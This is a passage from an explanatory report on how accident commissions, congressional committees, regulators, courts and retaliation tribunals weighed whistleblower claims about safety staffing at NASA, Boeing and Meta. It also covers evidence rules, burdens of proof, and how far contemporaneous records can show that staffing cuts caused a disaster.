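| Facebook understaffed its counter-terrorism team | Never tested | She did not work on that team, and the trials concerned other subjects |
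| Managers expected critical teams to make do with too few people | Never tested | She named no manager. Clegg's emails concern child safety, not the teams she described |
| Facebook could afford more safety staff and chose not to hire them | Supported by records for child safety only | Clegg's request for 45 people "was not funded" |
| Too few people reviewed posts from prominent accounts | Supported by records | An internal report put the share reviewed in 2020 at under 10 per cent. The September jury found deception about equal enforcement but did not rule on staffing |
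| Facebook had no software to detect abuse in Hindi or Bengali | Supported by records | An internal record from her own disclosures |
| English took 87 per cent of spending on misinformation | Contradicted in part | Newspapers that saw the documents gave 87 per cent as the share for the United States |
| Breaking up Civic Integrity cost Facebook expertise | Never tested | Facebook said it had moved the work to other teams. Haugen described the departure of seven colleagues |

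## What each kind of forum can and cannot decide

Most of Haugen's claims about staffing remain untested because judges and juries rule only on legal claims, and "the counter-espionage team was too small" is not a legal claim. The other forums that examined NASA, Boeing and Meta were limited in much the same way. Knowing what a forum had to decide, and how sure it had to be, helps in judging whether its result is proof for or against an insider.

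The table below compares six kinds of forum in the United States. A *subpoena* is a legal order to hand over records or give evidence, and *cross-examination* is questioning by the other side's lawyer. Most of the durations come from the NASA, Boeing and Meta cases, and other cases can be much faster or slower.

| Forum | Question | Power to get records | Cross-examination | Standard of proof | Time to a result | What it can order |
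|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident commission | What caused the accident? | Depends on the law that set it up. The NTSB can issue subpoenas | None by opposing lawyers | None fixed | 4 months (Challenger) to 17 months (door plug) | Nothing. It makes recommendations |
| Congressional committee | Should Congress change the law or watch an agency more closely? | Subpoenas | None. Members take turns to question witnesses | None | One morning (Haugen) to 18 months (737 MAX) | Nothing directly. It can propose laws |
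| Safety regulator | Did the company break a rule? | Inspections and subpoenas | Only if the company contests a penalty | Usually more likely than not, if contested | 20 months from the blowout to a proposed fine | Fines, limits on production, grounding |
| Civil court | Did the defendant break a legal duty? | Discovery | Yes, at trial | Usually more likely than not | Over two years (New Mexico's child safety verdict) | Damages, penalties, changes in conduct |
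| Criminal court | Did the defendant commit the crime charged? | Search warrants and grand jury subpoenas | Yes, at trial | Beyond reasonable doubt | Almost five years from charge to dismissal, with no trial (Boeing) | Prison, fines, probation |
| Retaliation tribunal | Did the employer punish someone for a protected report? | Exchange of records before a hearing | Yes, at the hearing | More likely than not for the employee, clear and convincing evidence for the employer's defence | Seven years without a final decision (John Barnett) | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation |

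### Commissions, hearings and regulators

An accident board investigates only after an accident. In 1995, José Garcia complained to President Clinton about cuts to shuttle checks, but no accident board examined the cuts until Columbia broke up more than seven years later. Social media has no accident board, so Haugen had to take her documents elsewhere.

Commissions are also short-lived. The Rogers Commission reported four months after its first hearing and then disbanded, so it could not make NASA give the new safety office the authority the commission had recommended. It had also been free to examine only the cause of the accident and related safety issues, as Manuel Lujan, the senior Republican on the House Committee on Science and Technology, pointed out when the committee opened its own Challenger hearings on 10 June 1986. Robert Roe, who chaired the hearing, said the committee did not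 mean to "simply rehash" the commission's work. The committee's wider brief proved useful, because the committee, not the commission, worked out how far NASA's safety staff had shrunk since 1970.

Congressional committees vary widely in how thoroughly they investigate, as the 737 MAX inquiry and Haugen's Senate hearing show. Testimony carries some weight because lying to Congress is a crime. But each member gets only a few minutes to ask questions, and no opposing lawyer follows up on vague answers. A witness's claim isn't confirmed just because nobody at the hearing challenged it.

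Some forums have to judge their own past work. Roe admitted that Congress had been "too shy in finding fault with NASA", and Lujan said the committee "may have been too trusting". The conflict is sharper for regulators. The FAA had certified the MAX and was inspecting the factory where workers left the bolts out of the door plug, so any finding that Boeing's checks were inadequate implied that the FAA had missed the problem. This gives a regulator a reason to treat failures as isolated lapses, which makes its findings against the company more convincing than those in the company's favour. The FAA went against its own interest when it confirmed part of John Barnett's complaint about the 787 factory in 2017, so that confirmation is stronger evidence than its failure to confirm the rest.

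### Why crash findings rarely reach a jury

The NTSB's conclusion about the door plug will probably never be evidence in the Alaska Airlines passengers' suits. Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's accident reports in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The NTSB applies the ban to reports that contain its analysis and finding of probable cause. Lawyers may still use its investigators' factual reports, which record details such as measurements and test results. Investigators can testify about what they observed, but not about who or what they think was to blame.

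There are two main reasons for the ban. First, the NTSB depends on manufacturers and airlines to help with its investigations, because they know their aircraft best, and they would be much less open if its conclusions could help defeat them in a lawsuit. Second, probable cause is an opinion that no opposing lawyer has tested through cross-examination. A jury might adopt it because it comes from a respected federal agency, instead of weighing the evidence itself.

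The passengers can therefore show a jury that the bolt holes were undamaged, but they need their own experts and Boeing's records to prove that poor training or oversight was to blame. If they lose, the verdict will not refute the NTSB's conclusion, since the jury will not have seen it. The ban doesn't cover reports by presidential commissions. Boisjoly cited the Rogers Commission's report throughout one of his suits against Morton Thiokol, and the judge used it to help explain why he had no case.

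### Settlements, dismissals and acquittals

A settlement stops the testing of a claim, usually with no admission by the company. Companies sometimes settle claims they expect to defeat. Suppose a company faces a suit for $10 million, its lawyers put the chance of losing at 20 per cent, and a trial would cost $1.5 million in fees. The average cost of going to trial is

0.20 × $10 million + $1.5 million = $3.5 million,

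so it makes financial sense to pay anything less than $3.5 million, even though the company would win four times out of five. It may pay more to keep its emails out of the newspapers. Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department was unusual because Boeing accepted responsibility in it for deceiving the FAA.

Courts can dismiss a case at several stages. At the earliest stage, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. A dismissal *with prejudice* is final and one *without prejudice* lets the claimant try again, but neither usually decides what happened.

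In July 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit by WhatsApp users who alleged that Meta, which owns the service, could read their encrypted messages. The complaint relied on unnamed whistleblowers and gave no facts to show how they knew this, according to National Law Review's *Anonymous and Unsubstantiated* (2026). Lin refused to punish the users' lawyers for bringing the case, and The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail* reports that she accepted the claims might still be true and let the users file again. The dismissal gives some reason to doubt the whistleblowers, because an informant who can't explain how they know something deserves less trust, but it doesn't show that Meta keeps messages private.

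A criminal jury can acquit a defendant it thinks probably lied. Jurors who think it 80 per cent likely that he lied should find against him in an ordinary civil suit, where more than 50 per cent is enough, but they should probably acquit him in a criminal trial, because a one in five chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors must also prove each element of the crime, including intent. The jury that acquitted the Boeing pilot Mark Forkner of fraud in 2022 may have doubted that he knew enough about MCAS to deceive anyone, or that he meant to. It did not have to decide whether the FAA had received false information, and its verdict did not cancel Boeing's admission.

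### What an aviation whistleblower has to prove

A ruling on retaliation is separate from a ruling on safety, though people often mistake the first for the second. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, and its manual for investigators gives an example of the difference. A roofer tells the agency that her employer provides no protection against falls, and the employer suspends her. Her whistleblower complaint concerns the suspension, and the investigators must refer her safety report about the missing protection to another office.

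The main aviation whistleblower law is AIR21, named after the 2000 act that created it. Its current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, covers companies that hold federal certificates to design, build or fly aircraft, along with their contractors and suppliers. The older version in the U.S. Code (2015) covered only air carriers and their contractors, so an aircraft manufacturer was covered only if it counted as a contractor.

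Suppose the invented valve factory supplies an aircraft maker. An inspector there complains to her manager, and the factory fires her a month later. She then has 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department.

She must first show that she made a protected report. The law protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about a violation, or an *alleged* violation, of an FAA rule or a federal aviation safety law. A complaint about resources can be hard to fit into this definition. Saying "We have too few inspectors" doesn't describe a violation unless a rule sets the number, though saying "We are signing off valves that nobody has checked" probably does describe one.

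The Labor Department's judges require the inspector to have had a *reasonable belief* that the factory was breaking a rule, even if she was wrong. The law itself does not contain that phrase. She must actually have believed it, and it must have been reasonable for someone with her training and knowledge to believe it. According to the Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*, the department also protects some employees who refuse to work. They must reasonably believe that conditions are unsafe, and must not have received an adequate explanation from a responsible official of why the conditions are safe.

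Next, the inspector must show on the balance of probabilities that her report was a *contributing factor* in her dismissal. National Law Review defines this as a factor that affects the outcome in any way, alone or with other factors. She normally has to show that someone involved in the decision knew about the report. Other useful evidence includes a short gap between the report and the firing, hostility towards the report, and signs that the employer's stated reason is false.

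The factory can still win if it proves by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have fired her anyway. This standard lies between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and has no official percentage. Suppose a judge thinks it 70 per cent likely that the inspector's report played some part in the firing, and 60 per cent likely that the factory would have fired her regardless because she was often late. She would lose under a law that made her prove she would otherwise have kept her job, since the chance of that is only 40 per cent. Under AIR21 she wins, because 70 per cent is enough to prove that the report played a part, and the factory's 60 per cent is too low to be clear and convincing.

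The judge never has to decide whether 60 inspectors were too few. A win for the whistleblower is still modest evidence about safety, because it means her concern was at least reasonable.

The department can order an employer to give the employee her job back, with lost pay and compensation. It can also order the employer to "abate the violation", but the violation is the retaliation, and the law does not let the department order a factory to hire inspectors.

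The department must reject a complaint without investigating if the employee cannot initially show that her report may have contributed to the employer's action against her. Under its rule in the Federal Register (2003), it must also stop if the employer can already prove its defence. Otherwise it has 60 days to investigate. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an *administrative law judge*, who works for the department. A review board can reconsider the judge's decision, and after that the loser can go to a federal appeals court. The law allows 120 days after the hearing for a final order but sets no firm limit on the time taken to arrange the hearing, so much of the delay can build up at that stage.

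### Boisjoly against Morton Thiokol

AIR21 did not exist when Boisjoly sued Morton Thiokol in 1987, and it would not have covered rocket motors for NASA. He brought two suits on other grounds, and both failed. In *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988), Judge Winder of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah dismissed every claim with prejudice and without a trial, except two racketeering claims that the parties agreed to drop.

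In the first suit, Boisjoly sought damages for himself. He said the company had threatened his job, attacked his reputation and taken him off the accident investigation after he testified. Winder called such behaviour "certainly not desirable" but ruled that it was not outrageous enough for a claim of emotional distress under Utah law. He also ruled that a spokesman's remark that Boisjoly was "impatient" was not damaging enough to be defamation. Boisjoly also relied on the federal criminal laws against intimidating witnesses, but Winder held that a private person could not sue under them. The antitrust claim failed because antitrust laws protect customers and competitors.

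A remark by the company's president, Charles Locke, might have mattered a great deal in a modern retaliation case. Boisjoly's lawyers quoted him as saying that some employees were testifying to the Rogers Commission and being "somewhat critical of NASA", so it was best for everyone to remove them from daily contact with the agency. Under a contributing-factor test, an employer who cites an employee's testimony as the reason for moving them has more or less conceded that the testimony contributed to the move. Winder had to decide only whether the remark was defamatory, and found that it was not.

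Boisjoly brought the second suit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf when a contractor defrauds it, and keep a share of any money recovered. He alleged that Morton Thiokol had charged NASA for defective motors, falsely certified that the launch was safe, and then collected a $75 million bonus.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found no fraud because, by Boisjoly's own account, NASA had known about the defects. His evidence that engineers had warned the agency therefore weakened his case. The court treated Marshall's knowledge as NASA's. The Rogers Commission had separated the Marshall managers who knew from the senior officials who did not, a distinction that mattered much more for safety. Both positions make sense, because a contractor that tells its customer's project office about a fault hasn't hidden it, even if the office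 doesn't tell senior officials.

The court also held that the launch recommendation Kilminster signed was "an engineering judgment", so it was neither true nor false as a statement of fact. That reasoning could make many claims about inadequate resources hard to bring as fraud. A contractor that calls its inspection staff sufficient may only have given an opinion, unlike one that states a false fact by inventing an inspection record.

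None of this contradicted Boisjoly's account of the O-rings. Winder summarised the commission's findings, including the engineers' objections to the launch, as background.

### Barnett against Boeing

John Barnett left Boeing in 2017 after 32 years, seven of them at the 787 factory. Fortune (2025) reports that he was suffering from panic attacks and post-traumatic stress, and that his lawyers began an AIR21 retaliation case in 2017. The law requires the Labor Department to tell the FAA about every AIR21 complaint, but the two agencies decide different questions. The FAA examined Barnett's safety claims, and the Labor Department had to determine why Boeing had treated him as it did.

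Barnett's retaliation case was still open in March 2024, when he was giving a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a hearing). He died that month, and the authorities later ruled his death a suicide, according to Claims Journal (2025). Some other whistleblower laws let an employee move a slow case to federal court, but OSHA's manual does not list AIR21 among them, so Barnett had to wait for the department.

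Barnett's family filed a separate wrongful-death suit in March 2025, which raised the further question of whether Boeing's treatment of him had contributed to his suicide. The two sides settled within two months. FOX 13 Seattle's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death* reports that the court notice was one page long and that Boeing had not yet answered the suit. Boeing said in a statement that it had reviewed and addressed the issues Barnett raised several years earlier.

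Boeing agreed to pay at least $50,000, and Barnett's mother dropped the claim that the company had contributed to his death, according to Citizen Digital's *Boeing settles lawsuit on wrongful death claim related to deceased whistleblower*. AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case* notes that Boeing continued to deny responsibility. Claims Journal reports that the sides also reached a "full, final and confidential settlement", so outsiders can't tell how much Boeing paid in total. The $50,000 minimum doesn't show how strong either case was. The best official evidence about Barnett's safety claims is still what the FAA found in 2017, before most people had heard of him.

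### Baig against Meta

Attaullah Baig's case depends on whether the law protects the kind of report he made. Baig began working on security at WhatsApp in 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) describes the suit he filed in September 2025. He alleged that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that attackers were taking over 100,000 users' accounts a day. He said he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about this in January 2024, filed a report with the SEC in November, and told Zuckerberg about that report in December. Meta fired him less than two months later, in February 2025.

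That timing would help Baig show that his reports were a contributing factor. Meta says it dismissed him for poor performance. WhatsApp also says he was a junior engineering manager with several directors above him, not its head of security, though his lawyer produced emails in which Meta employees used that title.

A WhatsApp spokesman added that the Labor Department had dismissed Baig's complaint. Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud that allows employees to go to federal court if the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days. Baig said in the suit that more than 180 days had passed without one. Both statements can be true, because an early dismissal by investigators isn't final while an employee can still contest it.

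Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of the SEC's rules, but it does not generally protect someone who reports that a product is unsafe. On 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's retaliation suit against Meta without prejudice. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she found Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's disclosure rules, and had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. According to Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, his security warnings also had nothing to do with the company's internal accounting controls. An engineer who reported an equally serious weakness in an aircraft would not have had to connect it to the company's accounts.

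Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) notes that Baig had also raised possible violations of a 2020 Federal Trade Commission order that required Facebook to improve its privacy protections. But Beeler was deciding whether Sarbanes-Oxley covered Baig's reports, and she did not rule on whether Meta had complied with the order or how many engineers could see users' data.

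By October 2026 Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently, arguing that it repeated theories the court had already rejected. Meta also argued that the complaint still did not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the suit survives, Baig's lawyers could use discovery to ask for his performance reviews and Meta's records of who had access to WhatsApp data.

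## Why records made at the time carry most weight

Meta's access logs would be better evidence in Attaullah Baig's suit than anything he or his managers now remember. People's memories shift once they know the outcome. An engineer who recalls after an accident that he never trusted a seal may be sincere but misremember how sure he was, and a manager who recalls no warning may also be sincere but wrong. A memo written before the accident isn't affected by hindsight. Its date and list of recipients also help to show who knew what, and when. Investigators can then compare it with other records whose writers didn't expect their accounts to be checked against each other.

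English judges openly prefer records made at the time. 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary documents* quotes Lady Justice Arden, an appeal judge, who called such records "of the very greatest importance". It also describes five ways of assessing a witness from a book by Lord Bingham, another senior judge, who put consistency with agreed or clearly proved facts first and the witness's demeanour last.

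### What a court will accept

American federal courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside the hearing that someone offers as proof that it is true. If an inspector at the invented valve factory emails the director to say that half the valves are going out unchecked, the email is hearsay when a customer offers it to prove that those valves weren't checked. It isn't hearsay when the customer offers it only to prove that the director was warned, because it would prove that even if the inspector had miscounted.

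The customer can probably use the email for both purposes anyway. Under the December 2024 edition of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. Those statements include what employees said about matters within their jobs while they worked there. This helps whistleblowers a good deal, because a warning that an engineer wrote at work can count as the company's statement even if the company ignored it. The rule doesn't let the factory offer its director's cheerful emails in its own defence. It also doesn't cover what employees say after they leave, so nothing Haugen said after leaving Facebook counts as Facebook's statement, though she could testify herself.

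Payroll and inspection logs usually qualify under the hearsay exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time, and the business must make and keep such records routinely. The other side can still object that the source or method was untrustworthy. A document isn't a business record just because a business has it, according to Indiana University's teaching notes. A memo raising an alarm may not qualify, because it is usually a one-off rather than a routine record.

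Whoever offers a document must also *authenticate* it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the document is sufficient. If one side presents part of a document, the other can insist that the jury hear any other part that fairness requires.

In April 2026 the US Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective from 1 December, that lets a witness's earlier statement serve as proof of the facts when it contradicts their testimony. Previously it could do so only if the witness had made it under oath, for example in a deposition. Otherwise lawyers could use it only to attack the witness's credibility, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains. Under the amendment, if a supplier's mechanic testifies that he never felt rushed, a text he sent a friend at the time saying he did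 could serve as proof that he felt rushed.

### When the record is missing

A gap in routine records can be evidence that something didn't happen, but how strong that evidence is depends on how reliably the records were kept. Boeing had no record of anyone opening the door plug that later blew out, even though someone clearly had opened it.

Courts are cautious about punishing a party that has lost evidence. The federal rule on lost electronic records, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, applies when a party should have kept something for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't replace it. A judge may then order whatever is needed to repair the damage to the other side. But the judge may presume that the lost material was unfavourable, or tell jurors that they may, only if the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of it. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in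 the journal Judicature, several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as enough before December 2015, and the law on physical evidence did not change then.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a man who accused police officers of excessive force wanted the jury to be allowed to count a missing video of his tasering against them. The appeals court held that a judge or jury must find that intent was more likely than not before imposing such a penalty.

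The rule would be a poor fit for Boeing's deleted security video from the days when workers opened and closed the door plug. The video was gone about eleven weeks before the blowout, when Boeing had no obvious reason to expect a lawsuit over that plane. The rule also doesn't cover a removal record that nobody ever made.

### The deciding records

| Dispute | Record | What people might have believed without it |
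|---|---|---|
| Challenger's launch | Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 | The engineers' alarm began with the cold forecast |
| NASA's safety workforce | Staff counts going back to 1970 | The cuts were an impression held by the staff who remained |
| Design of the 737 MAX | Boeing's notes on a test pilot's slow response to MCAS | Nobody at Boeing could have foreseen that pilots might react slowly |
| Production of the 737 MAX | Pierson's email of June 2018 | Pierson's concerns dated from after the crashes |
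| The door plug | A photograph of the closed plug at Renton | The bolts might have gone missing after the plane left the factory |
| Facebook's safety staff | Clegg's emails about 45 jobs | Only people well below Zuckerberg wanted more staff |

Other evidence would have undermined some of these beliefs. For example, several managers admitted under oath that Thiokol had first advised against launching Challenger. But without Pierson's and Clegg's emails, the public would have had little more than Pierson's later testimony about his warning, and no comparable proof that Facebook had left a specific staffing request unfunded.

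### Mark Forkner's messages

The prosecution of Mark Forkner is a hard case for the rule because a jury acquitted him even though he wrote his most damaging words two years before the first MAX crash. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX but flew only simulators, and he recommended to the FAA what training pilots would need.

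In 2015 Boeing told the FAA group that decides on training that MCAS worked only at high speed, between 70 and 80 per cent of the speed of sound. On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS seemed to come on at 20 per cent of the speed of sound, which is common around take-off and landing. He messaged a colleague, Patrik Gustavsson, that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Gustavsson replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

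Prosecutors treated the simulator session as the moment Forkner learned that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), he then contacted a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS was no longer limited to high-speed turns. A week after the session, Forkner proposed that the FAA delete MCAS from its report on pilot training, and he proposed it again in January. The report, which the FAA published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS or require simulator training. As evidence of motive, prosecutors cited a 2014 email in which Forkner predicted he would be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if the FAA required more training.

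The defence argued that Forkner had seen a simulator malfunction and did not learn of the change to MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. Its only witness, the Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported a malfunction at the time, that St. Germain had got it fixed, and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions Forkner was simulating. Forkner's lawyers also produced an engineering document that Boeing kept sending to his group without adding the change.

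The senior engineer, David Loffing, testified that Forkner had phoned him and that he had confirmed the change. But the defence pointed out that no email, text or memo mentioned the call. The judge had already dismissed two of the six charges because MCAS did not meet the legal definition of an aircraft "part", according to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by Forkner's lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin. On 23 March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of the other four charges, all for wire fraud.

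The jurors gave no reasons, but their verdict fits the rule better than it first appears. The defence could point to documents, while the prosecution relied on Loffing's memory to connect the messages to a deliberate deception. The word "unknowingly" also helps Forkner, because read literally it suggests that he had believed what he told the FAA until that day.

The simulator explanation is weak in one respect, because Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds eight months earlier, and Forkner's conclusion could have been right even if the simulator was faulty. Gustavsson wrote that they would have to update a description in the manual, which suggests he thought the aircraft had changed. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Denies Pilot Messaging Chat Shows Prior Knowledge of 737 MAX Flight* (2019), the full transcript did not make the simulator explanation obvious. But HeraldNet quotes a former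 Boeing pilot who recalled many reports of faults in that simulator, and Forkner mentioned in the chat with Gustavsson that he had signed some. Forkner was also repeating a simulator engineer's guess about the cause.

AJOT's *Ex-Boeing pilot charged with fraud in 737 Max probe* reports that Forkner's conduct had featured prominently in Boeing's agreement with prosecutors. Boeing accepted responsibility without a trial, so no jury weighed the messages against the company. Forkner's trial never explored how Boeing's instruction to keep training to a minimum had affected his group. His acquittal is therefore weak evidence about whether cost pressure damaged safety.

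### Selection, privilege and opinion

Leakers choose what to copy. If the valve factory's managers write 400 weekly reports and 12 of them (3 per cent) mention a shortage of inspectors, a newspaper that receives only those 12 will see a shortage in every report. The 12 may still describe a real danger, but readers would need the other 388 to tell whether the shortage lasted for years or for one winter. Haugen's files raise this problem. Legal discovery helps because the other side can ask for the remaining documents.

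Investigators also select records, and they do so with hindsight. Most of the shuttle's critical items had waivers by the time Columbia was lost, so after almost any shuttle accident, investigators could have found a waiver for the part that failed. It would have looked more ominous then than when managers signed it.

Companies can lawfully withhold some documents. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, and *work-product protection* covers material that a party prepares for an actual or expected lawsuit. The valve factory can't make its payroll records privileged by emailing them to a lawyer. But after an accident, its lawyers may commission a study of whether 60 inspectors were enough, to help prepare its defence. Outsiders may then know how many inspectors there were but never learn what the factory's own experts thought of the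 number.

Sharing a document late can also cause problems. Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, a month before the second crash, but they did not become public until October. Fortune (2019) reported that the FAA complained that Boeing had not told the agency about the messages as soon as the company found them.

Even an honest record can be wrong. In *Jaffé -v- Greybull Capital and others* (2024), the administrator of Wirecard, an insolvent German payments company, sued in the English High Court for about £12 million over an alleged lie at a meeting in 2016. One of his witnesses had made a note soon after the meeting. Wilberforce Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment on Jaffé v Greybull Capital LLP* reports that the judge considered the witnesses with conflicting accounts equally honest, but dismissed the claim. According to Reed Smith, the note drew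 on handwriting from the meeting, but the judge found it inaccurate after testing it against the parties' knowledge and motives. Someone who writes a memo calling a safety team too small can likewise be sincere but mistaken.

### Ranking records for a resource claim

The table lists kinds of record from strongest to weakest as evidence for claims about resources. For a claim of deliberate deception, a chat message might be stronger evidence than a ledger.

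| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and headcount ledgers | How many people or how much money a team had, and when that changed | They can't show how much the team needed |
| Refused staffing requests | A manager thought the team too small, and leaders knew and declined | Managers may ask for more than they need |
| Dated warnings with named recipients | Particular people received notice of a hazard or shortage | They may reflect one person's opinion |
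| Survey results | How many of those who replied shared a concern | The people who replied may be unusual |
| Chat messages | What someone thought in an unguarded moment | Jokes, guesses and missing context |
| Later recollection | Conversations that nobody wrote down | Hindsight and self-interest |

Ledgers carry the most weight, provided they cover the right team, because they show how many people it had, and everything else depends on that. A refused request for staff carries more weight than a general warning because the person making it had to name a number and ask someone who could approve it. Ideally, an investigator would have both the ledger and the request, and could compare the number requested with the size of the team.

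Surveys reach more people than a memo, but low response rates can distort their results. If 400 of a company's 1,000 employees reply and 156 of them (39 per cent) report undue pressure, the true share for the whole company could be anywhere from 15.6 per cent, if none of the 600 who didn't reply felt any, to 75.6 per cent, if all of them did.

Chat messages are candid but easy to misread. Forkner compared FAA engineers at a presentation to dogs watching television. The remark is good evidence of his contempt for them, but it does little to show that he hid anything from them.

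Recollection ranks last, but it deserves more weight when it harms the person giving it, as the managers' admissions about Thiokol's first advice did.

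## Proved staffing cuts and disputed blame

A payroll ledger can prove that a safety function shrank, but not that the cut caused an accident. To reach that conclusion, someone has to establish four things:

1. The safety function's resources fell, or were too low for its work.
2. With more resources, it would have noticed the hazard.
3. The people in charge would have acted on its warning.
4. Their action would have prevented the harm.

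All four have to be true, so small doubts add up. Suppose an investigator is 95 per cent sure that resources fell. Taking each step as true before judging the next, she puts the chance that a bigger staff would have noticed the hazard at 70 per cent, that managers would have listened at 50 per cent, and that this would have prevented the accident at 80 per cent. The chance that the whole argument holds is

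0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.27,

or about one in four, even though the cut itself is almost certain.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident stated that the shrinking safety workforce at Marshall had "adversely affected mission safety", but it did not find that staff cuts caused the disaster. It wrote that NASA's safety staff "should" have spotted the trend in O-ring damage, which is a judgement about their duty. It was more cautious about prevention, writing that an effective safety organisation "could have taken action to prevent" the accident, and that the accident "might have been avoided" if the programme had worked properly.

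### Testing the argument on real cases

Even the claim that resources were too low can be hard to establish. In October 1986, the House Committee on Science and Technology called NASA's safety programmes "grossly inadequate". It also worried that years of staff cuts and low government pay had left the agency without enough technical expertise to run the shuttle, but decided it had too little evidence for a formal finding. The 45 child-safety jobs that Nick Clegg requested at Facebook had never existed, so a claim about them has to be that the team was too small. Testing that claim requires a standard for how big the team should have been.

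Extra staff don't always notice the most important problems. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had full-time staff and had been reviewing the shuttle since 1971. It had looked at brakes, tyres, booster nozzles and much else, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joints. A second panel, on crew safety, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and then lapsed. The Commission thought this panel "might have identified" the kind of problem that destroyed Challenger, but the advisory panel's record makes that less likely.

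However, spotting the link between cold and O-ring damage did not take many people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reports in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, analysed it after the accident. NASA's safety staff could have done the same analysis at its existing size or with a few more people.

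The argument is often weakest on whether managers would have listened to additional safety staff. Engineers had already raised the danger before the Challenger launch, and one of Boeing's authorised representatives had asked what would happen if MCAS's single sensor failed. In both cases, managers might have overruled another safety specialist too. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's damaged wing, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they "simply listened and concurred".

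According to Vaughan, NASA's reviewers found it so hard to challenge anything because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they depended on each part's own engineers to tell them how it was performing. When the booster engineers defended their joint with calculations, people further up had no analysis of their own to dispute them with. More staff might have helped, provided they had the skill and time to redo the calculations.

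A warning also doesn't help if managers respond with the wrong remedy. In the summer of 1985 Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, heard that O-rings in a nozzle joint had eroded on an April flight. The booster managers said they would solve this by raising the pressure of the leak check, and Moore accepted their plan. According to the Commission, they had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded, probably because the pressure blew holes in the protective putty.

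The House Committee on Science and Technology found that engineers had recognised the problem early enough for NASA to design and build new joints before the accident. Whether there was enough time depends on the starting date. NASA needed 32 months after Challenger to redesign the joint and resume flights, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. If a strong safety office had forced a redesign in December 1982, when NASA classified the joint as having no backup, a 32-month effort would have ended in August 1985. Thiokol's seal team held its first official meeting that same month, too late to complete such an effort before the accident.

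The door-plug blowout is different because any one of the four missing bolts would have prevented it, but an extra inspector might not have known to check for them.

### Three explanations of Challenger

Investigators agree that an O-ring joint failed and that NASA had cut its safety staff, but they disagree about why NASA kept flying with a joint it knew was eroding.

The most familiar explanation is that production pressure overrode safety. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and it admitted that Congress and the White House had helped create the pressure. In the harshest version, managers knew the danger, broke NASA's rules on reporting it and risked the crew's lives to protect the schedule.

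Vaughan expected to confirm this version. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she was looking for an organisation that had broken rules, and that NASA seemed to fit. But after working through an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, she concluded that the launch was a mistake made by people who had followed the rules.

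Vaughan calls the process behind it the *normalization of deviance*. The original design allowed for no O-ring damage at all. When damage first appeared, engineers treated it as a new risk, found what looked like a local cause, fixed that, and calculated that the joint could tolerate the damage they had seen. Most of the flights that followed had no damage. When it appeared again, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, so the limit gradually rose. She thinks production pressure mattered mainly because it shaped what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed safety against the schedule.

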